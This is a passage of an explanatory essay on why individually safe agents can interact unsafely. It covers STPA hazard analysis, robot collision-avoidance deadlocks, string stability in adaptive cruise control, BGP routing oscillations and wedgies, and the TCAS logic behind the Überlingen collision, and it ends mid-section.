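Leveson's method of hazard analysis, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), starts from the accident that people want to prevent and works back to the instructions that could cause it. A pilot who sees danger ahead may break off a landing and climb away, which is called a go-around. Leveson and colleagues mention that at busy airports, aircraft doing this have come too close to others taking off from a perpendicular runway. An STPA of this problem could go as follows.

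1. The analysts name the loss and the hazard. The loss is a collision, and the hazard is two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation. This gives them a constraint: an aircraft that goes around must stay clear of any aircraft taking off across its path.
2. They draw the control structure. The tower clears aircraft to land and take off, and the pilots or flight software carry out the instructions. Radar and radio tell the tower what each aircraft is doing.
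3. They look for unsafe control actions. For each action, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to take it, to take it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Omitting a go-around is dangerous when a tractor is on the runway. Going around is dangerous when another aircraft is taking off across the path.
4. They work out how each unsafe action could come about. The arriving pilot may not know about the departure. The tower may have cleared the departure because it expected the other aircraft to land, and it may hear about the go-around several seconds too late.

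No component in this story is broken, and better pilot training would not help, since both choices can be dangerous. The tower could hold departures whenever an arriving aircraft might still go around across their path. Leveson and colleagues also conclude that the remedy is new procedures, new runways or a different distribution of traffic. They contrast the busy airport with an aircraft carrier, where even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing. Aborting is nearly always safe there because there is usually little other traffic around the ship.

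STPA doesn't require analysts to estimate how likely each event is, so it suits a system with no accident record. But analysts must know which controllers to include in the diagram. They can add "any unknown drone" as a category, but the resulting constraint protects people only if someone can keep unknown drones away from the runway.

### Mogul's list

Interaction failures may have too many causes to list, but they often look alike. In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006), the computer scientist Jeffrey Mogul called for tools to anticipate, detect, diagnose and reduce unwanted behaviour that engineers cannot easily predict from a system's components. He listed several recurring patterns, each with an equivalent in traffic.

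| Pattern | In computers | In traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Thrashing | A machine spends most of its time moving data in and out of memory | Tractors receive new routes so often that they mostly turn round |
| Unwanted synchronisation | Machines that should act at different times fall into step | Robotaxis with the same battery rule all reach the charger together |
| Oscillation | Work swings back and forth between two servers | Cars leave a jammed road for an empty one, jam it and go back |
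| Deadlock | Each program waits for another to finish | Four cars reach a four-way stop together and all wait |
| Livelock | Programs keep reacting to one another without progress | Two delivery robots keep dodging to the same side |
| Phase change | A little more load suddenly changes how the system behaves | A few more cars turn a flowing motorway into a jam |

*Asynchronous Networks* (2017) describes the deadlock at a four-way stop and adds that there is no easy way to change the logic to resolve it. Livelock is harder to spot than deadlock because every vehicle is still moving. Late information can cause oscillation. In *Handling emergent resource use oscillations* (2005), Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam describe this problem in computers that share resources with no one in charge. Each computer makes a reasonable choice based on an out-of-date report. Their unusual remedy was to feed some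 of the agents false information.

Some failures also outlast their triggers. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) describes computer systems that remain stuck because of feedback between components that all work correctly. This can happen when engineers join systems that would each recover on their own.

An airport could get stuck in the same way. Fog closes a runway for ten minutes, and the tower software brings arrivals in closer together to clear the queue. With less room between them, more aircraft have to abandon their landings and rejoin the queue. The queue stays long after the fog has gone, so the software keeps the spacing tight. Someone has to break the loop, perhaps by sending some flights to another airport.

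### Recovery instead of prediction

If nobody can foresee every clash, a sensible aim is to limit the damage from the unforeseen ones. Dulac and colleagues give the example of lifeboats, which are useful whatever makes a ship sink. A drone that can always reach a clear landing spot has similar protection.

Air traffic control shows how to limit coupling. Leveson and colleagues explain that it divides the sky into sectors, with a controlled handover when an aircraft passes between them. It also creates slack by keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous. Planners at the imagined airport could create slack by moving the drone's landing pad away from the taxiway, so that a standoff with a tractor would delay only some luggage.

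Rushby recommends strict partitions between programs that share a computer, so that one cannot overwrite another's memory or use up all the processing time. But partitions don't block physical links. His example is the Concorde, whose tyres could damage its fuel tanks. He also suggests monitoring the assumptions each component relies on and treating any component that violates one as failed. A tractor could then give up on a drone that had hovered longer than expected and ask the tower for another route.

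Early detection also depends on people reporting near misses. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after a confusing map and a misunderstanding with air traffic control. According to *Normal Accidents*, United Airlines had already warned its pilots of the hazard through an internal reporting programme, which TWA lacked. A national reporting system followed in 1975. NASA supervised it instead of the FAA, and people who reported incidents had immunity in all but extreme cases. An earlier FAA programme without that independence had failed because pilots and controllers didn't support it. Unrelated makers of drones and tractors would need a similar arrangement, since each might see only its own side of a near miss.

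These measures are expensive and reduce capacity. Wider gaps mean fewer landings per hour, and Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that loosely coupled designs are often less efficient. Rushby says that giving components more autonomy can reduce coupling, because they can then adapt when their neighbours fail. But he warns that intelligent components may also work against the goals of the whole system, so making agents more intelligent could prevent one interaction failure and cause another.

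### Airline safety and other objections

Airliners have become far more complicated over the decades, and flying has become much safer. Leveson and colleagues cite the low accident rate of commercial aircraft as evidence against Perrow, who placed aircraft among the complex and tightly coupled systems. They point out that mining, which he rated much lower on both complexity and coupling, has always been dangerous. They also cite the poor record of refineries and chemical plants, which they treat as examples of the manufacturing he rated low. That part of the criticism is mistaken, because the chart in *Accidents, Normal* lists chemical plants separately, among the complex and tightly coupled systems.

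Perrow answers that people made air traffic less tightly coupled with separation rules and narrow routes. This fits the history, and Leveson and colleagues give much the same explanation. But it is a large concession, since it means that designers did remove many of the failures. It also doesn't explain why aircraft, which remained complex, became so reliable.

Other researchers, among them Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers and concluded that good organisations can prevent such accidents through expertise, constant attention to problems and a habit of learning. Leveson and colleagues reply that the people in these organisations knew almost everything about their equipment, which seldom changed. They noted in 2009 that air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30 years, partly because attempts to bring in new technology had failed.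 An airport whose tractors and drones receive new software every few weeks has neither stable equipment nor staff who know it that well, so the airlines' safety record is poor evidence that the airport will be safe.

Perrow's theory is also hard to disprove. A crash seems to confirm it, and years without one show only that such crashes are rare. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, he admitted that he might have judged how tightly coupled some systems were partly from how often they had accidents. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow says that the *Challenger*, Bhopal, Chernobyl and *Exxon Valdez* disasters were not system accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes. Excluding these disasters gives the theory more content but leaves few great disasters to support it. For a fairer test, Leveson and colleagues suggest measuring complexity and coupling from a system's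 design instead of inferring them from its industry.

Sceptics also say that "emergent misbehaviour" is just another name for bugs. Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, a set of student comments on Mogul's paper, argued that software usually has an author who can see the whole system, so a failure to predict its behaviour is an ordinary design error. He accepted that ants and drivers are different, because each decides without knowing what the whole group is doing. Agents from unrelated makers also decide without that knowledge. *Perrow's `System Accidents'* makes the related point that the interface between two parts can count as a part. If so, the part that failed was the interface between the tractor and the drone, which neither company owned or had a duty to test.

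Rushby thinks emergent misbehaviour always results from ignorance. Traffic jams, for example, seem to appear from nowhere until the model includes the fact that fast cars can't overtake in heavy traffic and have to brake. On this view, engineers can design out any particular interaction failure once they understand it, just as they can give call waiting priority over call forwarding. They still need a way to recover from the failures they haven't found.

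## Do individually safe agents make a safe system?

Some safety properties that hold for a single agent also hold for any number of agents. The safe following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, for example, works as well for two thousand cars as for two. Other properties hold for each agent alone but fail when agents interact. Researchers have worked out how this happens in small robots, cruise control, internet routing and language models.

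### Two robots in a corridor

Many robots avoid moving objects with a method called velocity obstacles, which Fiorini and Shiller proposed in 1998, according to *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022). The robot calculates which velocities would lead to a collision if the other object kept its speed and direction, then picks a velocity outside that set, usually the one closest to its direct route.

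This works well as long as the other object keeps going as before, which a robot that is also dodging does not do. Suppose two delivery robots from different makers approach each other head-on in a wide corridor that runs east to west. They are 20 metres apart and each travels at 1 metre per second, so they will meet in ten seconds. Their centres must be at least a metre apart when they pass. Each planner therefore calculates that its robot needs to move sideways at 0.1 metres per second, and repeats the calculation every second.

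If one robot moves north and the other south, they separate at 0.2 metres per second, twice as fast as necessary. At the next update, each planner calculates that the other robot's movement is enough by itself, so both robots straighten. This puts them back on a collision course, and both dodge again. *Multi-Agent Obstacle Avoidance using Velocity Obstacles and Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes this oscillation. It does little harm in the corridor, because each dodge opens the gap by 20 centimetres and after five dodges the robots have the metre they need.

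The result is worse if one maker's robots always dodge to their right and the other's always dodge to their left, because two robots that meet head-on then move to the same side of the corridor. Each planner calculates that its robot would get clear by going straight while the other kept moving sideways, so both straighten together, still face to face, and then dodge to the same side again. Two seconds before they would meet, they are 4 metres apart and still directly in line, and either one would have to move sideways at about half a metre per second to get past.

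Two pedestrians trying to avoid each other sometimes keep stepping to the same side, usually without harm. Johnson (2019) points out in *The Colliding Reciprocal Dance Problem* that the same pattern can kill people when the agents are too heavy to change course quickly. The paper's example is the safety system that takes over a car shortly before a crash. If two such systems choose incompatible manoeuvres, the cars may not have time for a second try.

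### When only one maker adopts the fix

In 2008, van den Berg and colleagues proposed a remedy called reciprocal velocity obstacles, in which each robot makes half of the necessary change in velocity and leaves the other half to its neighbour. In the corridor, each robot would move sideways at 0.05 metres per second, in opposite directions. Neither planner would then straighten its robot's course, because the robots would be separating just fast enough to avoid a collision.

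*Improved Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robots with ORCA-FLC* (2025) notes that one robot can take a larger share of the avoidance effort if the other takes a correspondingly smaller one. But makers who have never spoken to each other may choose shares that don't add up to one.

Let the two robots' shares of the change be a and b. A robot with a share of 1 makes the whole change, as in the original method, and a robot with a share of 0 ignores the other. The error is the difference between how fast the robots are separating sideways and how fast they need to. At each update, one robot corrects its speed by a times the error and the other by b times the error. If they dodge to opposite sides and the sideways separation speed they need stays about the same, the two corrections together multiply the error by 1 − (a + b).

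| The two planners | a + b | Effect of each update on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the original method | 2 | Reverses it at full size, so the robots keep wobbling |
| Both use the reciprocal method | 1 | Removes it |
| One reciprocal, one original | 1.5 | Reverses it and halves it |
| One reciprocal, one that never reacts | 0.5 | Halves it |

So if only one maker adopts the fix, the wobble between its robots and the others still dies away. But the fix can make things worse when the other robot never reacts. *NH-TTC* (2019), which uses a similar rule, says that an agent still reaches a collision-free course after a few steps. Whether that is soon enough depends on the distance. In the corridor, a reciprocal robot facing one that drives straight ahead starts at half the sideways speed it needs and gradually speeds up. It passes with 99.9 centimetres between the centres, a millimetre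 short of the required metre. If it first detects the other robot only 6 metres away, it ends up 12 centimetres short, and the two scrape. A robot with the original method would have made the full change at once and got past.

A refined version called ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance) comes with a formal proof that any number of robots will avoid collisions. But *The impact of catastrophic collisions and collision avoidance on a swarming behavior* (2019) explains that ORCA calculates safe velocities on the assumption that the neighbour also runs ORCA. The proof is therefore an assume-guarantee proof, and it doesn't cover a robot whose maker chose another method.

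Sharing the effort also doesn't determine which way each robot should go. *Velocity Obstacle for Polytopic Collision Avoidance for Distributed Multi-robot Systems* (2023) says that the reciprocal method guarantees safety if the robots choose matching sides as well as suitable speeds. If two reciprocal robots in the corridor both head north, they will both straighten at the next update and begin again. A hybrid version reduces the problem by making it easier to pass a neighbour on one side than on the other.

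The basic method also requires perfect knowledge of the other robot's position, size and velocity, which is hard to get outside a simulation. *3-D Reciprocal Collision Avoidance on Physical Quadrotor Helicopters with On-Board Sensing* (2014), which applied the method to real drones, hypothesizes that sensing errors can bring back the dance, in which both robots keep dodging to the same side. *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* notes that robots in symmetrical positions can still end up in a deadlock. Airliners avoid having to guess by exchanging messages about which will climb and which will descend.

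### Speed waves in a line of cars

Robots that meet in a corridor interact only once, but on a motorway each car reacts to the one ahead, so a small disturbance can grow as it travels backwards. If one driver slows slightly and each driver behind slows a little more, traffic a kilometre back can stop for no visible reason.

Engineers measure this with a car's gain, which is the size of its speed change divided by that of the car ahead. If the car ahead slows by 10 km/h and the car behind it slows by 11, the gain is 1.1. A car's gain can be different for slow waves and quick ones, so engineers calculate it at every frequency. A line of cars is string stable if no car's gain is more than 1 at any frequency.

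The gains multiply along the line. In a line of ten cars that each have a gain of 1.1, a disturbance grows to 2.6 times its original size, so a slowdown of 10 km/h at the front becomes one of 26 km/h at the back. Suppose a mixed line has two cars from different makers with a gain of 0.9 each and a car from a third maker with a gain of 1.3. The product is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.05, so the disturbance grows slightly even though two of the three makers built cars that shrink it. Ten such groups in a row would make it 1.7 times as large. If the third maker reduced its car's gain to 1.2, the product would be 0.97, and the disturbance would shrink. The same car can therefore cause a jam in one line of traffic and do no harm in another, and the mix of cars changes at every motorway exit.

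A car can have a gain above 1 without anything being wrong with how it drives. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, distinguish string stability from local stability, which means that a car settles back to the right speed and distance as long as the car ahead drives steadily. They show the difference with a simple model. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps a car a set time behind the one ahead, say T seconds, and takes some time to adjust its speed, which the model represents by a lag of τ seconds. The car's gain is then

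gain = 1 / √((1 − Tτω²)² + T²ω²)

where ω is 2π divided by the period of the wave in seconds. With no lag, this becomes 1/√(1 + T²ω²), which is always below 1. *Adaptive Control of Heterogeneous Platoons with Guaranteed Collision Avoidance* (2025) uses a formula of that form for the ideal line of cars in its proof. With a lag, the gain rises above 1 for slow waves unless T is at least twice τ. Local stability requires only that both numbers are positive.

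A car that follows 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead with a lag of 1 second therefore passes the test for local stability but fails the one for string stability. Its gain peaks at 1.03, for waves that last about 15 seconds. Nobody in the car would notice an extra 3%, and an engineer testing it behind a single other car could easily miss it, but after 50 such cars the wave is five times as large.

### Cruise control on the test track

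In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven 2018 car models from two makes widely available in the United States. Each car followed a lead car that changed speed on a fixed schedule. The researchers could not inspect the makers' software, so they fitted a mathematical model to the behaviour they recorded over more than 1,200 miles and used it to calculate string stability. All seven cars were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest following distance the driver could choose.

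They then checked the calculation with a real line of cars. Seven identical cars, with cruise control set to the shortest following distance, followed a computer-driven car at 50 mph. When the lead car slowed to 44 mph, each car behind it slowed more than the one before. The last dropped below 25 mph, at which point its cruise control switched off and returned control to the driver. The slowdown grew from 6 mph to 25 mph, so each car multiplied it by about 1.23 on average. The fitted model had predicted a slowdown of only 21 mph, so the calculations may have understated the problem.

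All seven cars in the line were the same make, model and year, so the wave did not come from a clash between makers. A single firm could produce such a wave if it tested its cars only in pairs. However, *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019), which reported an earlier test of a 2015 luxury electric car, found that lines of moderate length could damp some disturbances even though the cruise control was string unstable. The tests of the seven models also did not compare the cars with human drivers, who make waves too.

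The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran trials with several makes of car at once and published the recordings in the OpenACC database. The first release covered 16 vehicles, 11 of them with commercial cruise control (*openACC. An open database of car-following experiments*, 2020). In one of the trials, Makridis, Mattas and colleagues (2020) found that even slight changes in the slope of the road could make a line of cars unstable.

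*Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control* (Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest of these trials, held in Hungary in October 2019. Ten cars from seven brands drove in a line, in several orders and at speeds of up to 60 km/h. The lead car braked on purpose on a nearly flat track, and tried to hold a constant speed on a second track with hills and curves.

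| Following distance | Flat track, change from the second car to the last | Hilly track | Traffic flow lost while speeding up again after one 20 km/h slowdown on the flat track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | More than doubled | Grew the most | 407 vehicles per hour |
| Medium | Stayed about the same | Not tested | 106 vehicles per hour |
| Long | Fell by almost half | Grew, but less | 4 vehicles per hour |

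Keeping longer gaps between cars, the easy remedy suggested by the flat-track results, may not be enough on hills, where the road disturbs every car in the line and not only the first. In one run on the hilly track with short gaps, the first car slowed to 26 km/h where the road turned from downhill to uphill, and the last car slowed to almost 10 km/h. In several cases, drivers or automatic emergency brakes intervened to prevent possible crashes. The researchers, who were in the cars, were not confident that even expert drivers could have avoided crashes if the lead car had braked harder.

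Longer gaps also take up road space. Only the short setting gave a steady flow close to that of human drivers, about 2,000 vehicles per hour. But after a larger slowdown, it lost so much flow that it did no better than the medium setting while traffic recovered. Ciuffo and colleagues therefore suggest a minimum gap in between.

The researchers also estimated how much each car damped or amplified disturbances. A Toyota RAV4 seemed to damp them in every condition, while a Mercedes GLE and a Mazda 3 seemed to account for their growth on the hilly track when all the cars kept long gaps. The researchers warn against treating these results as a ranking, because a car's place in the line may have affected its result. The results do suggest that some makers had already found a better design, although no law required it and a buyer would hardly notice the difference.

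Korbmacher and colleagues reviewed simulations, track tests and road tests in 2025 and concluded that commercial cruise control was still not string stable, because makers put a smooth, comfortable ride first. In one of the studies they reviewed, Knoop and colleagues drove seven cars with cruise control and automatic steering almost 500 kilometres on public roads, and found that lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable. But the review's tests of commercial systems date from 2021 or earlier, so they can't show how a 2026 model behaves.

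A few cars with gains well below 1 can steady a whole line, because each can offset several cars with gains slightly above 1. In a track experiment by Stern and colleagues, 21 cars driving in a circle formed stop-and-go waves. The waves largely disappeared when one car switched to an automatic controller that kept a long gap. *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found in simulation that one automated car could stabilise a line of 12 human-driven cars that all behaved differently. When only one or two cars in the middle of the Hungarian line kept long gaps, the whole line used 6 to 10% less energy.

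Radio links help too, because a car can react to braking ahead before its sensors detect the gap shrinking. When Milanés and Shladover tested a line of four cars, it was stable only with such a link. But links between cars of different brands work only if the makers adopt a shared protocol, and Korbmacher and colleagues doubt that this will happen soon.

Regulators have started to address string stability. Safety rules long didn't require it of ordinary cruise control, because that counts as a comfort feature for which the driver remains responsible. A proposal numbered among UNECE's *UN R171* (2024) documents adds string stability to the United Nations regulation on driver assistance, and the member countries have adopted it. UNECE's *String-stability requirements for DCAS vehicles* defines the systems concerned as those that give the driver sustained help with both speed and steering, which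 excludes cruise control that leaves all the steering to the driver.

### Three networks that never settle

A wave in a line of cars passes, but a proof about Internet routing shows that a group of agents can lack any stable state, even if every message arrives and nothing breaks.

The internet consists of many thousands of separately run networks, known as autonomous systems. Course slides from the University of Cambridge (2013) define one as a set of networks with a single routing policy. They all use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to neighbouring networks which destinations they can reach and by what route. Each operator decides how its network ranks the routes it receives. An operator may well prefer a longer route because it is cheaper.

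In the standard example of trouble, called the "bad gadget", three networks, A, B and C, can each reach a destination directly. Each prefers a route through a neighbour, A through B, B through C, and C through A. A network takes this detour only if the neighbour is using its own direct link, because it ranks any longer route below its direct one. At first, all three use their direct links.

1. A switches to the route through B.
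2. B switches to the route through C. This removes the route that A was using, so A goes direct again.
3. C switches to the route through A. B loses its route and goes direct again.
4. A switches back to the route through B. C loses its route and goes direct. The networks are now exactly where they were after step 1, and the cycle repeats.

Changing the order of moves would not help, because no combination of choices satisfies all three networks. Suppose A goes direct. Then C goes through A, which leaves B with only its direct link, and A prefers going through B to going direct. Suppose instead that A goes through B, so B is going direct. Then C cannot be going direct, or B would switch to going through C. So C must be going through A, but that is possible only if A is going direct, and A is going through B.

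Any two of the networks would settle immediately. Without C, for example, B would go direct and A would keep going through B. An engineer who tested every pair would therefore find nothing wrong. The same problem could arise among three courier firms at an airport if each firm's dispatch software preferred to put its parcels on the next firm's van whenever that van was making the trip, and to send its own van otherwise. The three programs could keep booking and cancelling places without any van leaving.

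### Networks that settle in the wrong place

Routing can also settle in a state that nobody intended. *BGP Wedgies* (Griffin and Huston, 2005) describes how this happens when companies have a main internet connection and a backup, as many do.

Suppose a company buys its main connection from a provider called Main and its backup from one called Spare. It asks Spare to use the backup link only if there is no other way to reach the company. Spare is itself a customer of a larger network, Large, which exchanges traffic with Main as an equal. Normally, Main tells Large that it can reach the company, and Large tells Spare. Spare then sends traffic for the company through Large and Main instead of over the backup link.

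One day the main connection fails. Main and Large withdraw their routes, so Spare starts using the backup link and announces it to Large, which passes the announcement on to Main. The company stays online, as planned.

An engineer then repairs the main connection, and Main announces its route to Large again. Large can now reach the company through Main, its equal, or through Spare, its paying customer. Like most networks, it prefers routes through customers, so it keeps using Spare. It therefore never announces the route through Main to Spare, which has no other route and continues to use the backup link. Traffic from Spare and Large goes over the backup indefinitely, although the main connection is working.

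Every link is up, and every network has the same rules as before the failure. Only the order of events is different. Someone who read all four networks' settings could not tell which of the two states the system was in.

The company can end this by itself if it knows how. It must shut down the backup link while that link is carrying its traffic, wait for the other networks to find the main route, and then switch the backup on again. If it has two backup providers, it must shut down both links at the same time, even though only one is carrying traffic, because shutting down only that one moves the traffic to the other. Griffin and Huston say that no operator can work out the cause from its own equipment, because the cause lies in the policies of networks it doesn't run. They also warn that an attacker could cause lasting damage by briefly interrupting one link. Network engineers can practise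 the recovery in the bgplab exercise *Resolve BGP Wedgies*.

Lixin Gao and Jennifer Rexford proved in 2001 that routing always settles if the networks meet three conditions:

- A network prefers routes through its customers to routes through its equals or its own providers.
- It passes on routes that it learned from an equal or a provider only to its customers.
- No chain of customers and providers forms a circle, so no network is indirectly its own provider.

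These conditions rule out the bad gadget. Suppose the destination is a customer of all three networks. A can prefer the route through B only if B is also A's customer. Likewise, C must be B's customer and A must be C's, but the conditions forbid such a circle.

The conditions also rule out the stuck backup, but only by forbidding the backup arrangement the company asked for. When Spare agrees to avoid the direct link, it ranks a route through its provider above a route through its own customer, which breaks the first condition. The company can have this kind of backup or the proof's guarantee that routing will return to normal, but not both.

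Nobody forces networks to meet the conditions, but most do because customers pay them for traffic and providers charge them for it, so the profitable choice is usually also the stable one. A network can check the first two conditions in its own settings, but the third depends on contracts between other companies. For makers of drones and robotaxis, nothing ensures that the most profitable rule for each company will produce a stable system.

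### Right or left for an ambulance

Large followed a sensible custom when it preferred its customer's route. Agents can also fail because they follow different customs, even if each custom is safe when everyone follows it.

Hammond and colleagues paired two language models as drivers, one trained on American rules for emergency vehicles and the other on Indian rules. In each run, an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. A third model described images of the scene in words, and each driving model responded with a simple action, such as moving to the right lane or keeping its speed. A run failed if conflicting actions blocked the ambulance's path. This happened in 77.5% of runs, compared with 5.0% for models without this training. Another language model had written the training examples, which were questions and answers about each country's rules, and the researchers had checked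 them by hand.

Although the experiment was small, chance can't explain the difference. If the runs were independent, the true failure rate would be roughly 62 to 88% for the trained pair and 1 to 17% for the untrained one. The cause is less certain, because the researchers do not report a test of two models trained on the *same* convention. That test would show whether some of the failures came from the training itself rather than the clash between conventions.

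The same failure can happen without language models. Suppose that 90% of the cars on a road pull right for an ambulance and 10% pull left, and that one car on the opposite side from the others blocks the way. If an ambulance comes up behind five cars, the chance that all five choose the same side is 59%, so it gets stuck 41% of the time even though every car follows its own rule.

Hammond and colleagues point out that agents with the same goal can solve the problem by communicating. One car can announce what it will do and the others can follow, since none gains by misleading the rest. But the cars need enough time and a common language. They also have to detect that they need to coordinate, and a car that has only ever met others that pull right has no reason to check which way the next one will pull.

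### Which properties add up

A safety property adds up if each maker can build it into its own agent without knowing which other agents will be present, and the group of agents then has the property too.

| What each agent does | What people want from the group | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a safe distance from the car ahead | No car hits another from behind | Yes, if the assumptions about braking are true |
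| Has a gain of at most 1 at every frequency | Speed waves do not grow | Yes |
| Returns to its own speed after a disturbance | Speed waves do not grow | No |
| Makes half the effort to avoid a collision | No collision | Only if the other agent does its half, on a matching side |
| Picks the best route for its owner | Traffic settles on the intended routes | Only under conditions like Gao and Rexford's |
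| Follows its own country's rule for ambulances | The ambulance gets through | Only if the others follow the same rule |

The limit on gain works for a whole line of cars because it restricts what each car passes on to others, while local stability concerns only how well a car itself recovers. If each car passes on no more than it receives, no number of cars can turn a small disturbance into a large one. The safe-distance rule works similarly, since each car limits how hard it brakes to protect the car behind. Makers tend to test properties like local stability, because they can measure them with one vehicle and buyers notice them.

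When a property of individual agents doesn't make the whole system safe, makers can often replace it with a stricter one that does, but someone has to give something up. Longer gaps between cars take up road space, and networks that follow Gao and Rexford's conditions lose a useful kind of backup. A maker that adopts the stricter property alone may benefit little, because a car with a low gain mostly helps the drivers behind it. That is a good reason to write such limits into common rules, as the United Nations has begun to do for driver assistance.

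Testing each car more strictly can't settle which side cars should pull over to for an ambulance, because right and left are equally safe. Either someone has to choose one side for all cars, or the cars have to agree when they meet.

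## Does a shared rule survive those who break it? Collision avoidance between aircraft

When two airliners get too close, their Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS) use radio to determine within seconds which aircraft will climb and which will descend. The first commercial units flew in 1990, and by 2007 more than 25,000 aircraft carried one (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007, *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*). International rules require TCAS on all turbine-powered aircraft with more than 19 passenger seats, whoever built them. TCAS chooses a manoeuvre automatically, but a pilot has to fly it, and pilots sometimes fly the opposite manoeuvre.

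### How two aircraft agree

Controllers normally keep aircraft three to five miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. When that fails, TCAS works in five steps.

1. Once a second, each aircraft sends out a radio interrogation. Transponders on nearby aircraft reply with their altitude, and the time the reply takes gives the distance. Every aircraft with TCAS also has a unique 24-bit transponder address.
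2. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines and calculates the time left until the aircraft are closest. Between 20 and 48 seconds before a predicted collision, depending on altitude, the pilots hear "traffic, traffic". If the danger remains, a resolution advisory follows at 15 to 35 seconds, usually an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed.
3. To choose a direction, TCAS compares a climb with a descent. In both calculations the pilot reacts after five seconds and reaches 1,500 feet per minute, while the other aircraft keeps its present vertical speed. TCAS picks whichever leaves more room. It never advises a turn, because its antenna measures direction too crudely.
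4. An aircraft that has chosen to climb sends the other a "do not climb" message, which leaves the other only advisories in the downward direction. It repeats the message every second until the advisory ends.
5. If both choose the same direction at once, the aircraft with the lower address keeps its choice and the other has to switch.

The tie-break works because both units apply the same rule, just as cars clear a path for an ambulance when they all pull right. Neither aircraft is better suited to climb, but their addresses always differ, so the rule gives both units the same answer. In *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2013) wrote that they knew of no case in service in which this exchange of messages had failed.

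Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, 25 seconds from a collision, and TCAS tells one pilot to climb and the other to descend. If the first pilot responds exactly as TCAS assumes, that aircraft will have climbed about 460 feet by the time they pass. If the other pilot descends in the same way, the aircraft pass about 920 feet apart. If the other pilot does nothing, they still pass about 460 feet apart. But if the pilot told to climb descends instead, at the same rate as the other, the aircraft remain on a collision course. The two TCAS units have no message for reporting that a pilot is disobeying.

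### Yaizu and Überlingen

In 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 carrying 677 people between them, converged near Yaizu in Japan. The controller told the 747 to descend while its collision-avoidance system, TCAS, advised a climb, and the crew at first followed the controller. The DC-10 was also descending, as its own TCAS advised. The 747's pilots avoided a collision by a few metres with a last-second manoeuvre, according to FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*.

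On the night of 1 July 2002, a DHL cargo Boeing 757 and a Russian Tupolev 154 carrying passengers were both flying at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. After a series of errors and technical problems at the control centre, the controller told the Tupolev to descend only 43 seconds before the aircraft would meet. Before the controller had finished speaking, the Tupolev's TCAS advised a climb and the 757's TCAS advised a descent. The 757's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. About 35 seconds later they collided, killing all 71 people on board.

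The controller, a central authority, and TCAS, a shared protocol, would each probably have kept the aircraft apart without the other. The aircraft collided about 1,100 feet below their original height, so if the 757 had carried no TCAS and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed well beneath it. If the controller had kept silent, the Tupolev's crew would presumably have climbed, as TCAS instructed. But the two sets of instructions conflicted, and TCAS receives no information about what controllers say.

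EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing for pilots from the European air traffic organisation, states that pilots must follow a TCAS advisory even if it contradicts the controller. TCAS therefore takes priority over the controller in the last half-minute before a possible collision. The rule helps only if pilots remember it under stress, and the engineers who investigated the Überlingen collision also found that TCAS could have done more to help a crew that followed its advisory.

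### Why neither advisory reversed

The version of TCAS on both aircraft, 7.0, could reverse its advice during an encounter, from "climb" to "descend" or the other way round. At Überlingen this would have told the Tupolev's crew to do what they were already doing, and the 757's crew to climb out of the way. Kuchar and Drumm explain that a reversal required four conditions:

- The aircraft that starts the reversal has the lower address.
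- Following its current advisory would not leave enough room.
- Following the opposite advisory would.
- The two aircraft are at least 100 feet apart in height.

The Tupolev had the lower address, so only its unit could start a reversal. That unit calculated the aircraft's future position on the assumption that the crew would follow the climb advisory, although the aircraft was descending. Until the last few seconds, the calculation showed enough separation.

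Giving the 757 the lower address would probably not have prevented the collision. Its crew was obeying TCAS, so its unit would have correctly predicted a collision and found that a climb would avoid it. But the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude throughout the descent, and TCAS could not reverse its advice when they were that close. The designers had added this limit to stop TCAS from reversing its advice just as two aircraft crossed in altitude.

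Version 7.1 changes both parts of the logic. It compares the aircraft's recent vertical speed with the advisory, and if the pilot is not complying, it predicts the path from the aircraft's actual motion. It also drops the 100-foot condition when both aircraft are climbing or both are descending. Kuchar and Drumm say these changes would have produced a reversal at Überlingen whichever aircraft had the lower address.

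Version 7.1 also replaced a confusing phrase in version 7.0, "adjust vertical speed, adjust", with "level off, level off". The old phrase always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots did the reverse. In French airspace in 2003, an Airbus A320 was climbing at 3,300 feet per minute towards a level 1,000 feet below another A320 when it received this advisory. The crew should have reduced the climb to 1,000 feet per minute but increased it to more than 6,000. The two aircraft passed 300 feet apart vertically and 0.8 nautical miles apart horizontally.

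EUROCONTROL's analysts had predicted the reversal flaw in early 2000, before either accident. But existing aircraft in European airspace had until 1 December 2015 to install version 7.1, and the worldwide deadline was 1 January 2017. Committees first had to agree on a new standard, and then thousands of operators had to install it.

### How often the flaw mattered

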